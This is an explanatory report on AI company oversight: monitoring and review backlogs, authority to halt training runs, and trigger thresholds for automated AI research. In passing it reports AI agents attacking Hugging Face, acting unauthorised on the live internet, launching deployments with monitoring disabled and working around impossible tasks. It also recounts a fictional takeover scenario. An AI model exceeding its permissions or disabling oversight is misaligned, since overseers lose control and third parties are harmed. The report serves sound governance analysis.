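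The June alarm at OpenAI looks like a failure to use existing capacity, because staff had the evidence and could have stopped the run. More reviewers might not have helped. Anthropic did lack capacity in the spring. It was producing training environments, the tasks on which a model practises, faster than it could vet them, and a person had to rule on each one that the automated checks flagged. During a month-long freeze on changes, it found problems in more than a tenth of the environments in use.

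### Fifty transcripts a week

Anthropic has also reported that its monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week as possibly harmful, and that people review about 50. Because the monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand, Pistillo and colleagues calculate that there are 50 to 100 million a week in total and that people read about one in every one or two million. These figures cover only the internal platform that Anthropic uses most. For OpenAI, Pistillo and colleagues infer that between 0.001 and 0.01 per cent of its agents' internal coding sessions go on to further review.

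A burst of flags could overwhelm the reviewers. In one hypothetical incident that produces 5,000 flags, people reading 50 a week would need 100 weeks to get through them all, and the agents could go on causing damage in the meantime.

The example is weaker than it looks, because 5,000 flags is only a twentieth of what Anthropic's monitors produce in an ordinary week. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) explains that a second automated stage removes false alarms and passes on about 50 transcripts a week. At the usual rate, 5,000 flags would leave two or three for a person to read. The backlog of 100 weeks would arise only if all 5,000 got through the filter, which is conceivable in a real incident, when most of the flags might be correct. But 50 may be just the number that the filter happens to pass on, in which case the staff could read more if they had to.

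Staff can also work faster in an emergency. Pistillo and colleagues accept this but say it is unclear whether it would be enough. If each transcript took an hour to read, 5,000 would occupy 125 people for a 40-hour week. A large company could find that many, and this spring Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. But that effort lasted months, and engineers who had never reviewed an agent's transcript would need training first. A company would have to choose and train reserve reviewers beforehand to have them ready within a day.

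A safety team also doesn't have to read every flag before it acts. If all 5,000 flags come from one evaluation, a handful may be enough to justify stopping it, and the team can read the rest later. The backlog is more serious when the flags come from unrelated work across the company, because stopping everything would be expensive and the team would have to find out which agents were dangerous. More reviewers would help only if they judged well under pressure.

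Even without a backlog, reviews can come too late to stop an attack. Anthropic reports that its reviews almost always happen within a week of the transcript, and within a few days when a model is newly in use. That is fast enough for studying how a model tends to behave, but the attack on Hugging Face was over in three days.

### How long outsiders get

Outside reviews took weeks. The ai.rud.is account of the gaps in Anthropic's monitoring mentions three weeks of work by a METR staff member. METR and Redwood Research published their 91-page analysis of one week at OpenAI on 26 August, just over five weeks after the company announced the incident. If AI progressed ten times faster than it does today, even three weeks would bring about seven months of progress at today's pace.

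More time would not help if outsiders could not see or publish the important evidence. A later METR study examined how much AI had accelerated research at Anthropic. Pistillo and colleagues call it the most extensive independent assessment so far, but the published version omits most of the decisive evidence, and a planned check on how much computing power went to safety was dropped midway.

After its incidents, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to prepare more carefully before testing. Evaluators should first have the model try to escape from the test environment under close supervision. They should also confirm that each task has a solution, because agents given an impossible task often look for other ways to finish it.

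The precautions are reasonable, since government testers have had trouble too. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. But if a company keeps its release date fixed, each day of preparation leaves one less day to test the model.

### Measuring the delay

Apollo Research, where Pistillo and colleagues work, wants AI companies to report a figure called time-to-review-and-patch. It adds the delays from an agent's action to the monitor's flag, from the flag to a person's review, and from the review to a fix. In the September incident, these were 15 minutes, 3 minutes and 2.5 hours, or about 2 hours and 48 minutes in total. Pistillo and colleagues describe this period as a temporary, unintended handover of control, because the agent can keep acting until somebody intervenes.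 They suggest that governments treat a sudden increase in the figure as an alarm, since it may mean that reviewers are overwhelmed.

Separate figures for the three delays would be more useful than the total, because each delay has a different remedy. A company whose flags come late needs better monitors, but OpenAI, judging by its September figures, needed a quicker way to get from review to stopping the run. By the end of August, Anthropic was running some tests with a monitor that blocks a suspicious action, ends the task and alerts a person. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to report separately the flags that AI resolves without human review. Otherwise a company could improve its figure by taking people out of the process.

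The measure would have missed much of what went wrong in 2026. It counts only problems that a monitor flags, so it would have omitted Anthropic's incidents for months. The June alarm at OpenAI might have counted as a successful review, because staff looked at it and decided they did not need to stop the run. The repairs of 5 and 6 July might have counted as a quick fix, although the agents were back on the internet by 8 July. A company could correct for this by counting from the original date whenever the same behaviour returns. The measure also leaves out the time until outsiders hear of an incident, which made up much of the delay in the wiki case and part of it in the Australian one.

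Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that each company publish how long it takes to build a system and how long to check one. If building time fell from six months to six weeks while checking still took two months, the company would have to delay its systems, check them less thoroughly or use them before the checks were complete. With these figures, outsiders could see the problem coming even if no incident had occurred. But a company could shorten its checking time by running shallower tests, so the figures would mean little unless outsiders knew what the checks involved.

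## Who may decide inside an AI company

When OpenAI's on-call staff let the agents' run continue in June 2026, the leaders in charge did not know about the message board. OpenAI needed someone on duty who understood the danger and had the authority to stop the run. It also needed a rule about when to wake someone more senior.

### The rules at three companies

People still make the most consequential decisions at the leading AI companies. Pistillo and colleagues list responsible scaling officers, chief scientists, chief executives and safety committees among the decision-makers. The companies differ mainly in who can overrule them.

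| Company and document | Who advises | Who decides | Who can overrule | Deadline for deciding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, policy of July 2026 | Internal experts, other staff, usually some outsiders | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board; in one case the board and a trust must approve first | None |
| OpenAI, framework of April 2025 | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate | The board, through its safety committee | None |
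| Google DeepMind, framework of 2025 | Safety and evaluation teams | An internal council | Senior management, though the framework gives it no specific role | None |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires staff to draft a Risk Report, an assessment of the dangers of the company's models and the safeguards against them. Colleagues then look for weaknesses in the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the assessment is good enough and what the company may train or deploy. The policy has no rule for what happens if the two disagree.

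The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally hear of the decision afterwards. Anthropic designed the trust as a body of five people with no financial stake in the company. A special class of shares gives the trust the power to select board members, eventually a majority (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). The trust also appoints its own new members. According to Anthropic, these include Ben Bernanke, who led the US central bank through the 2008 financial crisis. The trust could try to stop a training run by replacing directors, who might then replace the chief executive, but this would be slow.

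The board and the trust must both approve in advance only when Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger competitors' models already pose. That argument is most tempting in a close race, so in a fast takeoff this exception might become the normal procedure. The two bodies would then have to decide quickly, and they have had little practice.

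Anthropic's directors would at least have legal grounds to say no. The company is a public benefit corporation, and it points out that Delaware law lets the directors of such a company weigh its public purpose against shareholders' financial interests.

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a Safety Advisory Group of internal specialists recommends safeguards. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California that this committee could halt a release. The first version of the framework, from December 2023, let staff ask the advisory group to handle a rapidly developing risk urgently, but it set no time limit in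 hours.

Google DeepMind gives the decision to a group. Its Frontier Safety Framework requires a corporate governance body to find the safety case adequate before a model with certain dangerous capabilities goes on general release. The February 2025 version mentioned three councils that might approve a response plan, two at DeepMind and one at Google. An outsider can't tell from this which council would meet or who would make the final decision.

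### Decisions about internal use

Companies wrote many of these rules with public releases in mind. A release has a date, which the company can postpone. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face were running in an internal evaluation, and in an intelligence explosion the most important models might be used inside the company for months before any customer saw them.

Anthropic's policy covers internal use, and the Responsible Scaling Officer's duties include approving deployments. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August has a section on the review before a model goes into internal use and another in which Claude reviews the risk assessment, so AI is already among the advisers. But much of the outside scrutiny comes after internal use has begun. If Anthropic concludes that a model in internal use may be significantly riskier than the ones it has already analysed in public, it has 30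 days to publish an analysis. Risk Reports, which look back at earlier decisions about such models, appear every three to six months.

In thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Nathan Calvin objects that Anthropic's compliance framework, which is separate from its scaling policy, has no binding provisions on internal deployment. He also says that the 2026 rewrite of the scaling policy abandoned Anthropic's promise to slow or stop unilaterally if it could not show that the risk was under control. He is largely right about the promise. Anthropic still commits to delay in some circumstances, which depend on what its competitors are doing. Otherwise, according to the change log in Anthropic (2026), it remains free to pause. The chief executive can therefore order a stop but in most cases is not required to.

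None of the three companies has a deadline for the decision, though Anthropic has some for the steps around it. When its policy requires an outside review, the company must send the reviewers the report within a week of giving it to the board and the trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days. That could take 37 days, enough time at ten times today's pace for what is now about a year of progress. The board doesn't have to wait for the comments.

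A deadline can also make the work worse. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round of safety tests three days after its three-month limit. It then extended the limit to six months, because teams had been running frequent tests when they could have been improving the tests. Deadlines for decisions may work better if they apply only to a narrow question, such as whether a run should continue overnight, and the full assessment comes later.

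### Whether a power to stop is real

An organisation chart can show who may stop a training run, but not whether that person ever would. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose four requirements. A company should name the person responsible for the decision, not just a committee or job title. It should give the date the arrangement took effect and a number that others can check, such as how many decisions changed after somebody challenged them. It should also show that someone has used the power to stop a run, or tested it in front of independent observers, or admit that neither has happened.

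Anthropic meets part of this test. Its policy has a date and describes the job of the Responsible Scaling Officer, which Anthropic gave to its co-founder Jared Kaplan in October 2024. It has also delayed the start of training for its next model from November to January. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the delay is at least six weeks and that, according to chief executive Dario Amodei, no incident prompted it. Stopping without an emergency is good evidence that a company can stop, but here management delayed its own project. Only a case in which the officer, the board or the trust held up something Amodei wanted would show that anyone can stop him.

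The same is true of OpenAI. Its management used its power when it shut down a whole family of models after the Hugging Face attack. The equivalent evidence for the safety committee would be a dated release that it held back against management's wishes.

Rosenbacke and colleagues also warn against treating the number of stops as a score. A company that stops often may be vigilant, or it may have been careless earlier in the process. They think the number of decisions that changed after a challenge is more informative, though a company could inflate it by recording trivial changes. Three of the authors work on tools for this kind of decision review, so they have an interest in companies keeping such records.

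### The weekend OpenAI's board lost

OpenAI's board used its strongest power on Friday, November 17, 2023, when four of its six members dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. They gave almost no further explanation. Microsoft, the company's largest investor, had almost no warning and soon offered jobs to Altman and any staff who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Late the following Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

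The board's action would have passed most of the test that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose. It had named people, a date and a power that they had exercised, but the decision lasted less than five days. So it also matters whether a stop holds once it becomes expensive. The directors had the legal authority, but the employees and Microsoft could make the company nearly worthless by leaving.

A board might still be able to stop an AI project, despite what happened at OpenAI. A law firm that later reviewed Altman's dismissal for the company found that it came from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The firm also found that the directors had acted quickly, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond. Halting one training run for two weeks, with published reasons, is a much smaller step than removing a popular chief executive,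 and staff might accept it. The board could also prepare them by agreeing in advance on what a halt would involve.

The crisis also showed how much a board depends on the people it oversees for information. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. To address this problem, Anthropic's policy requires the company to brief the trust regularly and to share complete Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, who can report possible violations anonymously. If a complaint concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, the people who can receive it must include a board member. However, the board gets updates on these complaints only quarterly, unless the company has confirmed a serious safety problem.

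### One objection or a majority

Suppose a company gives the decision to five reviewers. Each of them recognises a bad proposal 70 per cent of the time and wrongly objects to a good one 10 per cent of the time. How well the group does depends on how many objections it takes to stop a proposal. If one is enough, and the reviewers judge independently, then

*chance of a stop = 1 − (1 − p)⁵*

where p is the chance that any one reviewer objects. For a bad proposal p is 0.7, so all five miss it only 0.2 per cent of the time. The other rules work out as follows.

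| Rule | Bad proposals stopped | Good proposals stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One objection is enough | 99.8% | 41% |
| Two objections are needed | 97% | 8% |
| A majority must object | 84% | 0.9% |
| Any of these, if all five err together | 70% | 10% |

Rocket launches use the one-objection rule. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe how the launch director asks each station in turn and holds the launch if any station answers "no-go". The rule makes sense when an error is irreversible and a delay lasts only a day. It makes less sense for a proposal to search hospital software for flaws before an attacker does, because stopping 41 per cent of good proposals would leave many hospitals unprotected.

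The choice of rule depends on how common bad proposals are and how much harm they do. If one proposal in ten is bad, the one-objection rule is better than a majority vote only if approving a bad proposal does more than about 22 times as much harm as blocking a good one. Releasing a model that can copy itself across the internet would easily meet that threshold, but a routine software patch probably wouldn't. Requiring two objections is a good compromise for many decisions, since it blocks nearly as many bad proposals as the one-objection rule and far fewer good ones.

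Toyota's factories have a similar compromise. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the andon cord, which any worker may pull to stop the production line without fear of punishment. The first pull summons a team leader, and the line stops only if the two can't fix the problem before the car reaches the end of the workstation. An AI company could likewise let any reviewer hold a proposal for a few hours, and require a second objection to hold it longer.

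All of this assumes that the reviewers make their mistakes independently. If all five read the same briefing and believe it, they are right or wrong together, and five reviewers are no better than one. The reality is probably somewhere in between. If the reviewers think independently in half of all cases and follow the briefing in the rest, the one-objection rule stops about 85 per cent of bad proposals rather than 99.8 per cent. Adding reviewers would do little to stop the other 15 per cent, because nearly all of those get through when the reviewers follow the briefing.

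A company can get more from its reviewers by making their judgments more independent. Reviewers could write down their votes before discussing the proposal, and at least one could work from the raw test results without seeing the briefing. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of NASA, where a separate team with its own managers and budget checks software that astronauts' lives depend on.

### The case for a small group, and against it

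Three people who know the system can be on a call within an hour, while a committee of fifteen may need days to find a time. A small group also makes it clear who is responsible, and fewer people can leak a security flaw before engineers fix it. When progress is ten times faster, a three-day wait for a meeting is equivalent to a month at the ordinary pace. These advantages probably justify letting a small group order a temporary halt, since a mistaken halt can be undone the next day.

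The objections are stronger when the group approves things. Three executives who have worked together for years, read the same briefing and have wealth that depends on the company are close to the case in the last row of the table. They may all lack a reason to disagree, and a junior researcher who has one may not be in the room. They would also be deciding for many people who had no say in choosing them.

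*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, that finds signs that its most advanced system, Agent-4, is working against it. After the news leaks, the government sets up an Oversight Committee of about ten company leaders and officials. They must decide whether to keep using the system while a Chinese rival is only months behind. The evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, and the committee is divided. In one ending, the committee keeps using the system and humanity loses control. In the other, it slows down and makes its AI safe, and a handful of people then hold more power than any government in history.

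The votes in the scenario are fictional, so they aren't evidence of how a real committee would behave. The scenario does show that the right decision about safety would not solve the problem of concentrated power, and might make it worse. A group created to handle an emergency should therefore have a fixed expiry date, and people outside it should be able to read its records. Its members should not be able to give the AI secret instructions.

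### The person on duty

The person with the authority to approve a new model will sometimes be asleep or off work. The attack on Hugging Face began on a Saturday. For events like that, a company needs to give whoever is on duty standing authority to stop a run without asking anyone.

Restarting a run should require more authority than stopping it. If the duty engineer can halt a run but only the named owner can resume it, a mistaken stop loses some hours of computing, and a tired engineer can't make a dangerous decision alone. The engineer also needs protection from blame, because an employee who expects to be criticised for wasting a night of expensive computing will look for reasons to let the run continue.

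Deputies can decide when the named owner is unreachable. If the owner can be reached within an hour 90 per cent of the time, one emergency in ten will have nobody to decide it within that hour. Adding two deputies who are equally easy to reach lowers the figure to one in a thousand, provided that the three people's absences are independent. A shared flight or company retreat could make them all unreachable at once. The order of succession has to be in writing, because otherwise two deputies may give opposite instructions.

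A company can combine a single decision owner with a committee. The committee can advise and veto irreversible steps, while one named person remains responsible for deciding on time. Rosenbacke and colleagues favour a named owner because otherwise no individual is clearly responsible. They also recognise that someone who is personally accountable may choose whatever is easiest to defend, so they would judge that person on the evidence for the decision and the handling of warnings, whatever the outcome.

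### Decisions that stay with people

As AI takes over more of the research, a company also has to decide what it will never let AI approve. Pistillo and colleagues find that it is still unclear which decisions the companies regard as non-delegable. Anthropic has told investors that it is considering human approval for "certain decisions", without specifying them. Pistillo and colleagues suggest candidates:

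- starting an expensive training run, or scaling up experiments
- deploying a model, inside the company or outside
- weakening the oversight of AI agents
- using a saved version of a model as the basis for further development
- pausing development, or retiring a model

The list of decisions reserved for people has to be short. Researchers may save and reuse versions of a model many times a week, and if every such choice needed senior approval, that approval would soon become a formality. Weakening oversight belongs at the top of the list, because an agent that can switch off its own monitoring can get around every other item. This has already happened on a small scale. Pistillo and colleagues report that OpenAI's agents have launched deployments with monitoring disabled. They want companies to disclose every case in which an agent made a decision reserved for people.

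Their proposal also gives shutting down agents and training runs as an example of a decision to reserve for humans. This seems wrong for emergencies. An automatic monitor can stop a run in seconds, while in OpenAI's September incident people took two and a half hours. Letting AI stop most things and reserving the restart for a person would be safer. The exceptions are monitors and safety experiments, since an AI could do harm by stopping them.

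### Whether an outsider can stop anything

Everyone described so far works for the company, sits on its board or belongs to a trust that the company created. Rosenbacke and colleagues found no AI company that had said who outside it can stop anything. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as an employee, but they will only be able to warn and publish.

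Rosenbacke and colleagues would use contracts to give supervisors the power they lack. A supervisor could block a short, published list of actions, such as starting a training run above a certain size or letting agents operate outside a closed test environment. The supervisor's pay would come from a fund financed by all participating companies, so that no company could cut it to punish an unwelcome decision. A concern would pass from a named manager to the board and then to an independent body, with a time limit at each step. The supervisor could impose a short emergency stop, which only the independent body could extend, and the company would have the right to a fast appeal.

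A company that signed such a contract alone could fall behind its rivals, so the stops would take effect only once enough companies had signed. A company could also withdraw when a stop became too expensive, much as OpenAI's staff and investors refused to accept the board's decision in 2023. Amodei has proposed a law that would let regulators block internal training as well as releases, and companies would find that harder to escape than a contract.

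In the meantime, each company could publish a list of who may stop what, and who can override them. This would take little effort and reveal nothing about how its models work. It would also expose gaps, such as a supervisor who may stop a training run but has no one on call at the weekend.

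## Writing trigger conditions in advance

Even when a company has published a list of who may stop a training run, those people still need to know when to do it. OpenAI's on-call staff had to work that out during the alarm of June 2026. With a trigger condition, people make part of the decision in advance, when they are calmer, by choosing what they will measure and what they will do if the number gets too high. AI companies have written such conditions since 2023. They have built safeguards because of them, but the conditions have been hard to measure and easy to rewrite.

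### The parts of a trigger

A usable trigger has seven parts. The indicator is what people measure, such as the share of hacking tasks that a model completes, and the threshold is the value at which they must act. The trigger also specifies who measures the indicator. The action is what they must do when the threshold is reached, and the deadline is how soon they must do it. The default action applies if nobody decides in time, and the end date is when the action lapses unless somebody renews it.

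A complete trigger might require a company to suspend a model's internal use within 24 hours if an outside evaluator finds that the model completes more than half of a fixed set of hacking tasks. Executives then have seven days to decide what to do. If they don't decide, the suspension continues, but it ends after 30 days unless the board renews it.

Without the deadline, staff could go on assessing the result while their colleagues kept using the model. The default action is needed because work would otherwise continue if nobody responded. The end date matters because people may hesitate to start a suspension if nobody knows how to end it.

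Stock exchanges have used triggers of this kind for decades. As Rosenbacke and colleagues point out, exchanges decide in advance when trading will stop, so that nobody has to decide in a panic. American exchanges adopted these "circuit breakers" after October 1987, when share prices fell by more than a fifth in one day. Since 2013, a fall of 7 per cent in the S&P 500 index from the previous day's close has stopped trading for 15 minutes. A fall of 13 per cent stops it for another 15 minutes, and a fall of 20 per cent ends trading for the day. The two short halts don't apply from 3.25 p.m., because the market closes at four.

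The 7 per cent rule has all seven parts. The indicator is the index, the exchanges measure it, and the halt begins immediately and ends automatically, without anyone having to decide. In March 2020, as Covid spread, the rule stopped trading on four days, and trading resumed after 15 minutes each time.

A badly placed threshold can worsen the problem it is meant to contain. In January 2016, China introduced a stock market circuit breaker with thresholds of 5 and 7 per cent. They were so close together that traders who saw the first halt hurried to sell before the second. The market hit both on two of the first four trading days, and the regulator suspended the rule. An AI company that sees a threshold coming might also hurry to finish a training run before anyone measures it.

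The comparison with AI fails mainly because AI capabilities are harder to measure. An exchange recalculates its index continuously, and buyers and sellers accept the same number. An AI company learns what a model can do only when somebody tests it, which can take days or weeks, and experts may disagree about what the result means. A model may have a dangerous ability for a month before anyone tests for it. An exchange also stops all its traders together, so none loses ground to the others, whereas a company that halts its own training doesn't stop its competitors.

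### If-then commitments since 2023

METR developed the idea of a safety policy built on triggers in 2023, and in September of that year Anthropic became the first company to pilot one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. OpenAI followed in December with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, and Google DeepMind in May 2024 with its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*. DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels, meaning levels at which a model may pose severe risks.

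People often call these promises if-then commitments. For instance, if a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the company would have to protect the model better against theft and misuse. Anthropic says it wanted a way to handle dangers that did not exist when it wrote the policy but could appear quickly. It described the safeguards for the near future in detail but left those for much more capable models largely undefined, expecting to fill them in later.

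Anthropic also hoped that publishing evidence that a model had crossed a threshold would persuade competitors and governments that they had to act too. By its own account, this mostly failed, but the commitments did work inside the company, where the need to satisfy them led staff to develop better filters against questions about weapons. Anthropic switched on the stricter set of protections in May 2025. Although this account is the company's assessment of its own policy, the filters exist, and other developers have adopted similar ones.

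### The thresholds for automated AI research

For a fast takeoff, the most important thresholds concern AI that does AI research. Anthropic added one in October 2024, split it into two levels in March 2025, and reworded it in April and July 2026. Anthropic's current conditions are in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), and OpenAI's are in the 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*. The April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* still has critical levels for machine-learning research, and the table gives the conditions from 2025.

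| Company | Condition | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Models could "fully substitute" for all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or AI progress doubles in pace, plausibly because of automation | Delay in some competitive situations until there is a strong safety argument; outside review of heavily redacted Risk Reports |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | High: as useful as giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical: a superhuman AI researcher, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | High: stronger security. Critical: a halt until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
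| Google DeepMind, 2025 | AI has substantially accelerated AI progress, or could automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at comparable cost | An approved safety case before release |

DeepMind has since extended its approach to large-scale use of such models inside the company, in a passage quoted on the website AI for Less Suffering. This closes an important gap in rules written mainly for public releases.

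Anthropic's threshold applies when the pace of progress doubles, while OpenAI's Critical level requires a fivefold acceleration that lasts several months. In OpenAI's example, a new generation of models might then take four weeks. If "several months" means three, about three generations would arrive before the condition was met, and the company would have made as much progress as in 15 months at the 2024 pace. OpenAI's other condition, a superhuman AI researcher, could apply sooner, but someone would have to establish that the AI was superhuman.

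In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much compute and algorithms that are three times as efficient, which together give a ninefold gain in effective compute. To reach Anthropic's "double the rate of progress", a year would have to bring two such gains, or 81-fold. Doubling researchers' productivity might not be enough, because twice the input doesn't necessarily give twice the progress.

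In the July revision, Anthropic decided that AI making research much faster would not meet the threshold if progress from other sources slowed by the same amount, since the overall pace would be unchanged and the trend might simply continue. This reasoning makes sense for detecting the start of an explosion, but it is less suitable for oversight, because AI would be doing most of the research and people might understand less of it, even though the overall pace looked normal. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

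### A threshold that may soon apply

In November 2026 Anthropic reportedly amended its S-1, the document an American company files before selling shares to the public, to warn that it may soon reach its own threshold for sharply accelerated progress driven by AI. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch report, says the company had not found that any current model was past the threshold and was still evaluating the data.

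Companies list risks in such filings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is weaker evidence than a forecast would be. But other evidence supports it. According to Pistillo and colleagues, METR studied Anthropic and concluded that AI was probably helping the company improve its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The threshold is similar, but it concerns overall capabilities and compares progress with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research.

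Anthropic also admitted in the filing that it had not always recognised a significant acceleration immediately, and that it might not recognise a future one in time. A trigger based on the pace of progress is of little use if the company learns of a change in pace months later.

Even a prompt finding would not necessarily lead to a delay. Anthropic promises to delay in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until it matches them. Neither promise applies if a careless rival is close behind. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, and concedes that it will often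 lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

Of the seven parts, this trigger specifies the indicator and threshold in detail, but the others much less fully. Anthropic takes the measurement itself, with no deadline for deciding whether a model has crossed the threshold and no default action if staff can't tell. The company is considering changes to the policy to preserve human control over the development of its most advanced models. These changes might strengthen the trigger, but Anthropic would be rewriting it just when it may be about to apply.

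### How early a trigger must fire

A trigger has to fire before a model becomes dangerous, because people need time to respond. How early depends on how fast AI improves. Suppose that capability doubles every N days and a response takes D days. During the response, capability grows by a factor of 2^(D/N). If the company must finish its response before capability reaches the danger level, then

*trigger level = danger level / 2^(D/N)*

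Pistillo and colleagues put the current doubling time at roughly four months, or 122 days. If a response takes 30 days, the trigger can be set at 84 per cent of the danger level. At ten times today's pace, the doubling time drops to about 12 days, and the trigger for the same response must be set at 18 per cent.

This assumes somebody is measuring all the time, as an exchange does. If a company tests only at intervals, a model may cross the trigger level the day after a test, and nobody will find out until the next one. In the worst case, this delay adds the whole interval to the response time.

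| Response and testing | Trigger level with a 122-day doubling | Trigger level with a 12-day doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days, continuous measurement | 98% | 84% |
| 30 days, continuous measurement | 84% | 18% |
| 30 days, weekly tests | 81% | 12% |
| 30 days, monthly tests | 71% | 3% |
| 30 days, quarterly tests | 50% | 0.1% |

Quarterly tests are tolerable at today's pace if the company acts at half the danger level. At ten times the pace they are useless, because the company would have to act at a thousandth of the danger level, and no test could tell a model at that point from a harmless one. If the company measured continuously and cut its response from 30 days to three, it could keep the first row's trigger of 84 per cent of the danger level even when progress was ten times faster.

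Companies can also schedule tests by progress instead of by date. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 called for a full assessment whenever effective compute had quadrupled, or after six months of improvements made after training. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, it takes about seven and a half months to quadruple. At ten times that pace it would take 23 days, so the assessments would automatically become more frequent, while a six-month schedule would not change.

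### What the formula assumes

The formula works only on scales where doubling is meaningful, such as task length, and many indices don't qualify. If an index rises by 15 points a year, a company should subtract the rise expected during its response time instead of dividing. For a 30-day response, that rise is about 1.2 points at today's pace and 12 points at ten times that pace.

The formula also assumes steady growth during the response. In a takeoff, growth might speed up while people were still deciding. If the doubling time fell from 12 days to six halfway through a 30-day response, the trigger would have to be at 7 per cent instead of 18. This is hard to correct for if Ord is right that nobody can tell an explosion from a temporary spurt in the first months.

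Capability may also arrive in jumps. If each new model is four times as capable as the last, one training run can take a developer from half the danger level to double it, and a trigger at 84 per cent of that level would fire only after the danger level had been passed. The developer would have to act before training a successor to any model above a quarter of the danger level, which requires a forecast of what the successor will be able to do. Anthropic's threshold allows for this because it covers a doubling that the company expects as well as one it observes.

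The hardest assumption to justify is that people know the danger level. Nobody has measured how capable a model must be before it can take over a company's research, or do so without its overseers noticing. The formula sets the trigger in proportion to the estimated danger level, so if the true level is half the estimate, the trigger has to be half as high too.

A very early trigger also has drawbacks. Suppose a company prepares for capability to double every 12 days and sets its trigger at 18 per cent, but capability keeps doubling every 122 days. The trigger will fire about ten months before the model becomes dangerous. If the rule requires the company to halt all training, the company will soon want to drop it.

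Anthropic's first policy had a fixed margin, a sixfold buffer in effective compute. Anthropic dropped it in 2024 because the science of testing was too immature to determine the exact margin. The objection is fair, but uncertainty about a margin is a reason to make it larger or to match the action to the evidence. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, a sixfold buffer gives about ten months of warning. At ten times that pace, it would give about one month.

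Staged triggers are a better solution. A company can take a small step at the early trigger, such as testing weekly and preparing reserve reviewers, and keep the halt for a later one. In April 2026 Google DeepMind added something similar to its framework in certain domains, called tracked capability levels. Its announcement (Google DeepMind, 2025, since updated) describes them as a further level for spotting possible risks. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the new version, welcomes them but objects that the framework still relies on the company's own judgement, with little accountability to outsiders. Anthropic also thinks earlier and easier-to-measure thresholds may be sensible, but has not set any for automated research.

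### Tests that run out

A trigger works only while its test can still distinguish between models. METR's time horizon, one of the best-known measures of AI capability, is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. In May 2026, METR's page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview had already scored at least 16 hours.

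Suppose a company had promised to act when a model's time horizon reached 40 hours. A model with a horizon of 20 hours and one with a horizon of 80 would both score "at least 16", so the company could not tell whether it had to act. If horizons doubled every four months, the company's models would go from 16 hours to 64 in eight months without a reliable measurement along the way. Longer tasks would help, but someone has to design them and pay skilled people to attempt them, and faster AI progress doesn't by itself speed up these steps.

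A trigger condition could state that any model scoring above the test's reliable range counts as having crossed the threshold until a better test shows otherwise. Because the developer wants to continue, it would then have a reason to pay for the better test.

Another approach is to use several indicators. Chan and colleagues argue in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that standard tests can mislead because they concentrate on software engineering, and because people may struggle to work faster even with a system that scores well. They propose 14 measures, including how researchers spend their time, how much a company spends on compute compared with staff, and which actions its AI agents may take without permission. None is reliable alone, but if a company used AI for more of its important decisions while reviewers found more defects in its work, the combination would be alarming.

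Some of these figures are harder for a model to distort than a test score, and a company could collect them daily. But they lag behind capability, because a model may have been able to do a job for months before anyone gives it that job.

### When nobody can rule it out

Other tests produce results that the trigger doesn't cover. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue convincingly that the risk of them helping someone make a biological weapon is low. Passing doesn't show that the risk is high either, because making a weapon also takes practical skills. Anthropic calls this uncertainty the "zone of ambiguity". The company supported a laboratory trial to measure the risk better, but the results were ambiguous. More powerful models also become available before such studies end.

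OpenAI ran into the same difficulty with hacking. On 7 August 2026, it announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in an unreleased model, Astra. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the threshold. Only on 1 September did OpenAI name Astra its first model at the Critical level. The classification mattered because OpenAI requires safeguards during development for a Critical model, but only before deployment for a High one.

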